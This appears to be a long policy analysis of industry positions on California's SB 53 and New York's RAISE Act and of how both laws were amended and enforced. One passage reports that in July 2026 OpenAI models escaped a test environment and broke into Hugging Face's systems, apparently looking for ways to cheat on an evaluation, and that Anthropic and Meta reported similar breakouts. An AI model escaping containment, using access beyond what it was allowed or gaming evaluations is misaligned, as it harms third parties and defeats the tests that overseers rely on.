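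Anthropic also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047, and it approved of the exemptions for startups. But it thought SB 53 was too weak in places. It worried that the threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. It did not ask legislators to restore the independent audit requirement they had just removed.

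### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He wrote on X that Anthropic was spreading fear to get its way, and blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, about his fears of powerful AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements, repeated that Anthropic preferred a federal standard, and said that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers.

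Some facts support Sacks. Anthropic gave Wiener's office technical assistance with the bill. The law mostly requires what Anthropic was already doing, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a rival with weaker practices. Anthropic said openly that it wanted a "level playing field".

Regulatory capture usually means protecting established companies from new ones, but SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on established companies, including Anthropic. Amodei answered this point well. Any competitive advantage the law gave Anthropic was over other large developers that disclosed less, not over the startups Sacks said he was defending. Anthropic also asked for more detailed disclosures, which would have increased its own work. Its position on SB 53 is also consistent with the conditional support it offered SB 1047 the year before.

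Sacks had a better case about future laws than about SB 53 as it stood. Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules and worried that the computing threshold was too high to cover some dangerous models. If a later law lowered that threshold, it could reach smaller companies, and Anthropic would have helped create the system that burdened them. That would not show that Anthropic had intended this result, because a company that sincerely feared small but dangerous models would ask for the same changes.

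### OpenAI

In a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, noted that the company had announced it would sign the code. OpenAI had also agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models for national-security risks.

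Lehane did not name SB 53 or object to safety frameworks, incident reports or any other particular duty in it. Formally, then, OpenAI was asking California to accept other arrangements as compliance, not to drop the duties.

The practical effect could still have been much the same. Transformer pointed out that the European code obliges developers to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full. The federal route was looser still, because Lehane did not say that a federal agreement would have to provide for public disclosure, incident reporting or whistleblower protection. A developer might have let CAISI test its models, published nothing, and still satisfied a transparency law. Lehane argued that federal agencies, unlike a state, can run tests that require sensitive information and national-security expertise. That is a good reason to encourage federal testing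 but a weaker one to excuse companies from SB 53, because a state does not need classified information to require a company to publish a document.

The final law gave OpenAI only part of what it wanted, since it has a provision for accepting equally strict federal rules but not the European code. After the signing, an OpenAI spokesperson said that, "if implemented correctly", the law would be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Lehane continued to argue for national rules, citing railroads, aviation and the internet as precedents.

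Compliance costs probably don't explain OpenAI's own resistance. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote that large firms can absorb these costs while "early-stage teams often cannot", and asked California to spare small developers. The bill already largely spared them through its revenue threshold, which legislators raised the following month. Lehane also warned about liability rules that might drive startups out of the state, but SB 53 created no new liability for harm. He seems to have been writing about California's AI bills in general, or about an older idea of what Wiener wanted.

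Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, did not believe that the company cared much about harmonizing rules. Transformer reported that he called its position "very disingenuous" because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and that he suspected its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". That is a fair test, since a company that wants federal rules should be able to say which ones. In OpenAI's favor, it had voluntarily accepted real duties under the European code.

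Journalists have disagreed about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* listed OpenAI and Meta among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, but *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relayed a Politico report that neither had publicly opposed it. The documents support Politico's report. Neither company is on the register of opponents, and the letter that GovTech cited as opposition does not name the bill. The most accurate description is that OpenAI did not publicly oppose SB 53 but sought a way around it.

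### Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI

Meta accepted the bill shortly before Newsom signed it. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a September interview with the senator, reports that Meta described SB 53 as a step toward the balanced regulation it wanted. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step in that direction", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta did not name any requirement it liked or disliked in either statement.

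Meta approved of SB 53 even though the law may have required more of it than of its rivals. Transformer described Meta as the exception among frontier companies in not signing the European code, and Anthropic did not include Meta in its list of developers with practices like its own. If cost had been Meta's main concern, one might have expected it to resist more than OpenAI did. Meta may have changed its position because SB 53 dropped the duty of care behind its 2024 complaint about open models. But in August 2025 Meta had also launched a super PAC for California elections, which the San Francisco Public Press described as meant to resist regulation.

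Google took no public position on SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In 2024, it had publicly opposed SB 1047 unless legislators amended it. Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are not among the supporters or opponents that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in September. The companies may have stayed silent because they found the bill tolerable, were content to let associations speak for them, or saw no benefit in publicly fighting a popular bill. There is too little evidence to tell which of these explanations is right.

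The trade associations' positions do not establish where each member company stood. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of the large AI companies, had called on Newsom to veto the bill. If so, they opposed the final text more firmly than their published letters suggest. But Meta praised the law, and the companies that stayed silent may also have disagreed with the veto request.

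### Andreessen Horowitz and the startups

Andreessen Horowitz did not register a position on SB 53, but it criticized the law more sharply than any of the developers did. Collin McCune, the venture capital firm's head of government affairs, said after the signing that the law had "some thoughtful provisions" for startups. But he objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, which he said "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players" (quoted in Lima-Strong).

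The law's text gives this warning little support. Most startups never train a model with 10^26 operations, so SB 53 does not regulate them. A startup that crosses the threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue has only the basic duties of a smaller frontier developer. It does not need a safety framework, and the law's fines apply only to large developers.

These duties, such as publishing a model's release date and intended uses, cost very little compared with the training costs of more than $100 million that Andreessen Horowitz itself had called routine in 2024. Critics from the other side thought the law covered almost no companies. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five above both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

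The law as it stands also seems unlikely to entrench those five companies, because the full duties apply to them and not to their small competitors. The $500 million revenue threshold could discourage a company from growing past it, but few companies would give up revenue on that scale to avoid publishing a safety framework. Because the threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, a growing company also has some warning before the full duties apply.

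McCune made a better argument to Reuters, saying the "biggest danger" of SB 53 was the precedent it set, as GovTech reported. He argued that if states took the lead in governing a national market, startups could face 50 compliance regimes that they lacked the resources to navigate. This argument doesn't depend on what SB 53 requires of startups today. A small company might easily satisfy one state's disclosure rule and still struggle with dozens of rules that define an incident differently, set different deadlines and change every year. It would also have to pay for legal research, even on laws that turned out not to apply to it.

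The threshold could also change, since the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on the law's scope every year from 2027. Even if nobody amends the law, more small companies will cross the computing threshold as better chips make 10^26 operations cheaper.

Later events partly support McCune's argument, since states did treat SB 53 as something to build on. Within a year, OpenAI was supporting laws in New York and Illinois with stronger requirements than California's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But the argument works as a defense of startups only if the later laws also apply to startups. A series of state laws that all applied to the same five or six companies would be a nuisance for them but cost a typical startup almost nothing.

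McCune said that the federal government should lead, and he called recent talks with the House and Senate about a federal standard encouraging. His firm also continued to argue against state AI laws on constitutional grounds, as the United States Studies Centre noted. His statements on SB 53 raise objections of cost, jurisdiction and principle. The cost objection is weak for this law, and the jurisdiction objection best explains his emphasis on precedent.

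### The law in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its plan described how it evaluates and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. Anthropic had published a safety policy for years, so it mostly had to adapt existing documents rather than create a new process.

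In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had registered in support of the bill, made the first prominent accusation that a company had violated SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

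Before 2026, this dispute would have been only about whether OpenAI had kept a promise. Now it was also about whether the company had broken the law, which gives outsiders more leverage. But the dispute also exposes a weakness in a law that enforces each company's own words. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, so companies have an incentive to make theirs vaguer when they next revise them.

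In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts. According to The Next Web, citing Politico, none of these incidents triggered SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily.

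This is because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and an AI system that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone can fall outside the other categories too. Officials may have learned something from the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but the public would not know.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It now called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model bypassing a third party's security to get confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Both requests went beyond transparency because they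 would require developers to address risks as well as describe them. The legislative session had only days left, so a quick change was unlikely.

In 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept federal and European arrangements in place of its own, but a year later it asked the state to demand more. That reversal is hard to reconcile with a firm objection to state regulation, although Lehane still wanted a national law. OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states should adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, welcomed the later request but found it "a little funny" that OpenAI described itself as a supporter of SB 53, given how it had behaved during the negotiations.

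OpenAI may have learned from the attack, or it may have already decided to pay for the new safeguards and wanted its rivals to pay too. It said that tighter security had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat" protecting established developers if they eventually applied to more companies, though he said the protections might still be necessary. His argument is stronger than McCune's warning about the original law, because monitoring a model throughout training costs far more than publishing a document about it.

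OpenAI's remarks concern safeguards that SB 53 did not require, so they are not evidence of what the law costs. The best evidence of its cost is indirect. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalize what it and several competitors already did, and OpenAI said that large companies could absorb compliance costs. Neither company gave a figure, and a company that expected a serious burden would have had good reason to publish one.

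There is also little sign of enforcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez and The Next Web both covered the law at length in August 2026, nearly eight months after it took effect, and neither mentioned a fine. Brundage had warned at the signing that the penalties were weak even compared with those of the EU's AI Act (Fortune, 2025). The emergency office and the attorney general must begin sending the legislature annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblowers by 1 January 2027. These reports will provide the first official figures, but they will combine the cases and leave out names, so they may show how often developers report incidents but not which developers do.

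### The case against any disclosure rule

McCune objected that SB 53 regulates how companies develop AI, an objection that would apply even if compliance were free. He argued that states should use consumer protection laws and similar measures against harmful uses rather than dictate how technologists build their products. In *The Precautionary Empire*, an essay published on 4 September 2025, McCune complained that policymakers praise entrepreneurs and then propose laws that would make it practically impossible for them to compete.

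The accelerationist version of this view has the moral premise that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded McCune's firm, argued this in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He embraced the word "accelerationism" and listed the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe, among the enemies of progress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a less dramatic case in his book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argued that people should be free to experiment with a new technology unless those who want to restrict it can show that it is likely to do serious harm.

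Neither Andreessen nor Thierer was writing about SB 53 in these works, and their arguments don't fit a disclosure law well. SB 53 does not require anyone to wait for permission or prove that a model is safe. If publishing a safety framework delays a model by a few days, very few lives can depend on the delay. Someone who accepts either writer's premises could therefore regard SB 53 as a less burdensome alternative to the laws they really fear.

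Opponents' best reply is that disclosure laws rarely stay limited to disclosure. Once a state collects information about possible dangers, its officials have material for stricter rules and a reason to write them. Supporters of SB 53 make a similar point but see it as an advantage. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called its requirements "evidence-generating policy" that would help target future regulation, according to the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI's request in August 2026 similarly moved from safety reporting to mandatory monitoring. An opponent who thinks the later rules would be harmful has a coherent reason to resist even a mild first law.

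But this reply assumes that the later rules would be mistaken. If the disclosures reveal a serious danger, stricter rules may be justified, and by Thierer's standard somebody has to produce the evidence of harm. Developers hold most of that evidence. Opponents can't easily insist that regulators prove a danger before acting while also opposing a law that would let them find out whether it exists. An opponent could answer that independent researchers can test released models without the state's help. That is true of many risks, but not of those that arise inside a company before release.

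The Hugging Face attack is an example of such a risk, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate only harmful uses. The harm occurred during development, which McCune wanted the law to leave alone, and no customer had misused the models because OpenAI had not released them. A defender of his view could say that existing laws on hacking and negligence might already make a developer pay for such damage, and that the threat of lawsuits gives it enough reason to be careful. The defender could add that SB 53 did not prevent the attack or even require OpenAI to report it. These are reasonable objections to the law as written, but they are weaker arguments against having any rules about development, since a lawsuit can begin only after somebody has discovered the harm and traced it to a developer.

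Some skeptics of AI regulation did not object to SB 53. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently left his post as a White House AI adviser, called SB 53 and its New York counterpart "technically sophisticated", as quoted by Project Liberty. He told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would do little to calm an average American's worries about AI companies, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". Ball had opposed the liability provisions in SB 1047 but could accept a disclosure law without them. McCune, by contrast, distinguished between regulating the use of AI and regulating its development.

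## New York's RAISE Act, from the first bill to the amended law

New York lawmakers passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53, a much less strict bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, only after legislative leaders agreed to replace nearly all of it with wording from the California law. Most of the public letters against the RAISE Act were written about the June bill, so they are weaker evidence of what their writers think of a transparency law.

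### The June bill

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations, as in SB 53, and also cost more than $100 million in computing. The definition also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called knowledge distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

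Before deploying a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions and give state officials a nearly complete copy on request. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These were disclosure duties, though demanding ones, and MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* called the measure "primarily a transparency bill".

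The bill also required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it banned them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. "Deploy" included a developer's own use of a model for anything except development, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban could have applied to a model that was never released to the public.

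MultiState and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* both described the ban as covering models that the developer itself judged too dangerous. The bill's text was stricter, because the developer's judgement was not decisive. The attorney general could have sued over a model that had passed all of its developer's tests, and sought an injunction as well as a fine. As under SB 1047, a developer could have followed its published protocol exactly and still violated the law.

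The fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, were also on the scale of SB 1047's. Unlike SB 1047's, they applied to any breach of the bill's duties, although a court had to consider severity. The June bill did not include SB 1047's requirements for audits and a shutdown capability.

Someone who opposed this bill may therefore have been objecting to the same things as in 2024.

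### Who opposed it, and what they asked for

In the spring, eight organizations and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had opposed the bill in a letter to legislative leaders. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* reproduces the letter. The organizations included NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, CCIA, R Street and TechFreedom. The letter addressed an earlier draft, which required annual independent audits and tied fines to a company's computing costs and headcount. Lawmakers removed both provisions before the vote. Bores said the industry had refused to accept audits, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

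These concessions did not satisfy the coalition's most active members. NetChoice and CCIA asked Hochul for a veto on 17 June, five days after the bill passed, and the Chamber of Progress later did the same. Cost could still have been their reason, because the bill retained a release ban and fines of up to $30 million.

CCIA (2025) focused on liability, saying the bill would make developers responsible for uses they could not control and eliminate the legal protections they rely on to manage that risk. The June text contains no clause that removes such protections. It rules out private lawsuits under the act and preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. It also excludes harm caused by another person unless the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the person's act was a foreseeable and probable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented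 it. CCIA may have been describing an earlier draft. The complaint still had some basis, because the attorney general could have fined a developer for weak safeguards against misuse.

CCIA's position is also somewhat inconsistent with its complaint that September about SB 53's revenue threshold. New York's June bill had no revenue test. CCIA did not have to support the bill for that reason, but it gave the bill no credit for the omission in its public statement.

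The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions that promotes open-source AI, wrote to legislative leaders two days before the bill passed. It argued that the bill would be "a de facto ban" on large open models in New York, because their developers cannot supervise what other people do with them (AI Alliance, 2025). This was the best argument against the June text. Users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and it was unclear how a court would treat a developer that had foreseen this. But "ban" was an exaggeration, since the bill prohibited only releases that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

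New York's technology industry association was less categorical. Tech:NYC (2025) said on 18 June that the bill was well-intentioned but "misses the mark" and would burden startups and smaller companies. It offered to work with policymakers on a better framework and did not explicitly ask for a veto.

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of early-stage AI startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill while the legislature was still considering it. The network sent lawmakers a memo against the bill and other AI bills, urging them to "revise these bills", according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The memo warned that teachers, students and domestic violence services could face legal trouble for using AI. The RAISE Act could not have had that effect on people who merely use AI, although the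 memo also covered bills with a broader reach. After the vote, the network's campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, instead urged readers to tell Hochul to veto the act.

No frontier developer signed any of these letters in its own name. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The spending shows that they cared about the bill, but it doesn't show whether they wanted it amended or vetoed.

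None of the letters from the coalition, NetChoice and the AI Alliance proposes replacement wording, whereas the California Chamber of Commerce sent Wiener a detailed list of changes to SB 53. Bores told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill and that some had responded with "very substantive engagement". He contrasted them with venture capital groups in California that had declined to suggest edits and then spent money to defeat the bill. Bores was not a neutral witness, but the public letters are consistent with his account.

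### Arguments that also apply to a disclosure law

A few of the opponents' arguments would apply even to a bill that only required disclosure. NetChoice made the most explicit one in *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (Hedger, 2025), arguing that requiring a company to describe how it reduces the risk of critical harm compels speech and so raises a First Amendment problem. NetChoice relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court found that a California law compelled speech by making businesses give opinions about potential harms from their websites.

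The analogy is reasonable for a safety framework, in which a developer has to discuss dangers that may never materialize. It is weaker for plain facts such as a release date, and the appeals court's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York. But if Hedger is right, lowering a fine or raising a threshold cannot solve the problem, and it would affect a federal disclosure law as much as a state one. He ends his letter by asking for an "innovation-friendly" federal approach, but by his own argument that could not include a federal version of SB 53's safety frameworks. NetChoice can therefore claim to object on principle more credibly than any other opponent in New York, although Hedger listed this point last of five and gave more space to liability and vague wording.

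The AI Alliance also objected to the disclosures themselves. It called the safety protocol "busy work" that would distract developers from managing risk, and said the number of operations used in training was a poor measure of danger. Both complaints also apply to SB 53. The first is hard to reconcile with the fact that several of the largest developers had been publishing similar documents voluntarily.

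In its spring letter, the coalition recommended targeted rules on specific misuses of AI instead of "pre-emptive regulation of foundational models". NetChoice, R Street and TechFreedom, which signed the letter, had taken the same view of SB 1047 in 2024. None of the three had registered against SB 53, but the New York letter is some evidence that their view had not changed. The coalition also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's university computing project, if models were so dangerous. The exemption survives in the final law, and the criticism of it is fair, but it is a poor reason to leave everyone else unregulated.

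### The campaign for a veto

Hochul took six months to decide, and opponents spent much of that time trying to influence her. By early August, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a push for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Transformer found that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and organizing online petitions.

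The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act and at least $57,000 on Facebook ads. People saw the Google ads more than six million times, and some of the Facebook ads supplied a form letter to send to the governor. Ads on X warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs in New York.

The campaign page said the law would impose "crushing costs on startups" and help entrenched companies. This claim was more plausible in New York than in California. Because the June bill's threshold was based on computing spending, not revenue, it could have applied in full to a well-funded startup with nothing to sell. Transformer gave former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as a likely example. But such a company can afford a compliance lawyer, and the bill, like SB 53, did not cover most startups.

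The AI Alliance ran its own campaign. Its web page claimed that the act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or on a model distilled from one. But the $5 million figure determined only whether a distilled model counted as a frontier model, and a developer had no duties unless it had also spent more than $100 million in total. According to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), the group spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on ads in the month before the signing, and the ads may have reached more than two million people.

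After Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, opponents who mainly feared conflicting state rules could have asked Hochul to copy California's law as a compromise. But in November, groups including NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were still pressing her to reject the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Their demand for a veto may have been a bargaining position, since New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed. Bores later said that some people in the industry, whom he did not name, had presented SB 53 as the ceiling for AI safety law.

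Supporters lobbied Hochul too. On 12 December she received a letter from more than 150 New York parents, which The Tech Oversight Project (2025) had organized with ParentsTogether.

### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that makes the agreed changes. Hochul first proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors could not accept this, and the talks seemed to stall for a time.

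The legislature won back several points. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred, instead of California's 15 days. Their frameworks would have to describe "in detail" how they *handle* risks, rather than how they *approach* them, as in Hochul's draft. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, would oversee the law. In exchange, lawmakers gave up the release ban and the threshold based on computing costs.

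Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. In a press release reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she said the act built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Her stated reason for aligning the two laws resembled the opponents' complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but she used it to justify a second state law.

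The amending bill passed the Senate 58–1 on 28 January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), and the Assembly on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March. Read literally, the stricter June bill had taken effect about a week earlier, 90 days after the first signing. The amendment postponed the law's effective date to 1 January 2027.

This sequence has led to errors in some accounts of the law. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, for example, lists an annual independent audit as a requirement, but neither the bill that passed nor the amended law includes one.

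### What the amended law requires

The table compares the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, with the June bill and SB 53.

| Provision | June 2025 bill | Amended RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
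| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to the risk | Those in the developer's own framework | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
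| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Every three months, confidential | Every three months, confidential |
| Registration and fees | None | Large developers | None |
| Main recipient of reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Special whistleblower protection | None | None | Yes |
| In force | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

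The enacted law does not replace the release ban with another limit on releases. A large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model, and then do what it has described. The law does not forbid the developer from releasing a risky model if its framework allows the release. Route Fifty reported that developers would only have to provide a warning in their safety plans, but the enacted text does not require such a warning.

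The 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents is the best-known difference from California, but it matters less than it seems to because the amended law adopts SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The June bill's broader definition included a model acting without a user's request, the theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of controls, provided the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York now requires faster reports than California, but about far fewer events than the June bill covered.

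OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in did not trigger SB 53, and it probably would not have triggered the amended RAISE Act either. Under the June bill, it would have been much harder for OpenAI to argue that it had nothing to report.

The requirement to describe safety practices "in detail", similar to wording that California dropped from SB 53, may prove more useful. It gives New York's attorney general a stronger case against a developer whose framework is too vague to violate. The two states' framework requirements are the same for most purposes, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats them as identical.

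In some ways the amended law goes further than the June bill. It extends basic transparency reports and incident reporting to all frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, although only large ones can be fined under its general penalty clause. It requires the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. It also makes large developers register, renew every two years and pay for the new office. Privately held companies must identify anyone who owns 5% or more of them. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration, and failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. This restriction depends on paperwork and payment, not on whether a model is safe, so the law is still a transparency law.

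The new office has the most open-ended power. It may write rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including the submission of safety frameworks to the state. In California, the legislature would have to approve comparable changes to SB 53's scope, so opponents who worry that disclosure laws will expand have more reason to worry about New York's law.

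### Who changed position

Tech:NYC changed its position the most. In June it had said the bill would squander New York's leadership in AI. On the day Hochul signed it, the group called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". That shift would be expected from a group concerned about cost and consistency, since Hochul had removed the most expensive duties and copied California's wording.

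The American Innovators Network also softened its position, but less. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the group said it shared the law's aim of greater transparency and appreciated Hochul's amendments for small companies. But it still worried that the law added to a "growing patchwork" for small developers, and it called for a federal framework.

Both groups' descriptions of the amended law are accurate. It left less of a patchwork of state laws than the June bill would have, but more than a veto would have. But New York adds very little to a small developer's burden. Beyond what California requires, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold only has to report incidents sooner, and it does not have to register or pay fees. A company that only uses or builds on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance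 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out.

The network therefore shifted its objection from cost to jurisdiction after the amendments gave it most of what it could have wanted on cost. It also said that New York should focus on "harmful uses" of AI. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the network's backers, made a similar objection to SB 53.

OpenAI did not sign any of the letters against the June bill, and by August 2026 The Next Web counted it among the supporters of New York's law. That law is much like the one OpenAI had tried to get around in California, but with a shorter deadline and a registration fee. OpenAI's support suggests that it had become more willing to accept state rules, though it doesn't show that the company would have accepted the June bill, which contained a release ban that had since been removed.

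Anthropic is also absent from the letters. It had already endorsed SB 53, and the amended act would require little more of the company than SB 53 did, so Anthropic had no obvious reason to resist.

The amendments addressed the AI Alliance's fear of a ban on open models and most of NetChoice's complaints about liability, but both groups' objections to compulsory disclosure apply equally to the original bill and the final law. Leading the Future, the super PAC network, kept attacking the RAISE Act and campaigned against Bores.

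### Registration and enforcement

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who became deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. A state spokesperson declined to say how officials would act against a company that failed to register.

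The Department of Financial Services has issued guidance on some practical details. Developers must file each summary of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, unless they agree another schedule with the office. They must warn the police about an imminent danger within 24 hours and still file the 72-hour report to DIGIT. Members of the public may also report suspected incidents. From 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents and any changes to the law that it recommends.

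Officials have also prepared to check what developers tell them. Along with the portal, Hochul opened a research center at Binghamton University, where more than 80 New York scientists will contribute to independent tests of AI systems. The center will also help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* noted that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot study models still in development. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

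A testing center and a dedicated enforcement unit could make the law more burdensome than its text suggests, particularly if officials start to question the quality of the frameworks they review. Developers who had accepted the law's wording would then have reason to object to its cost.

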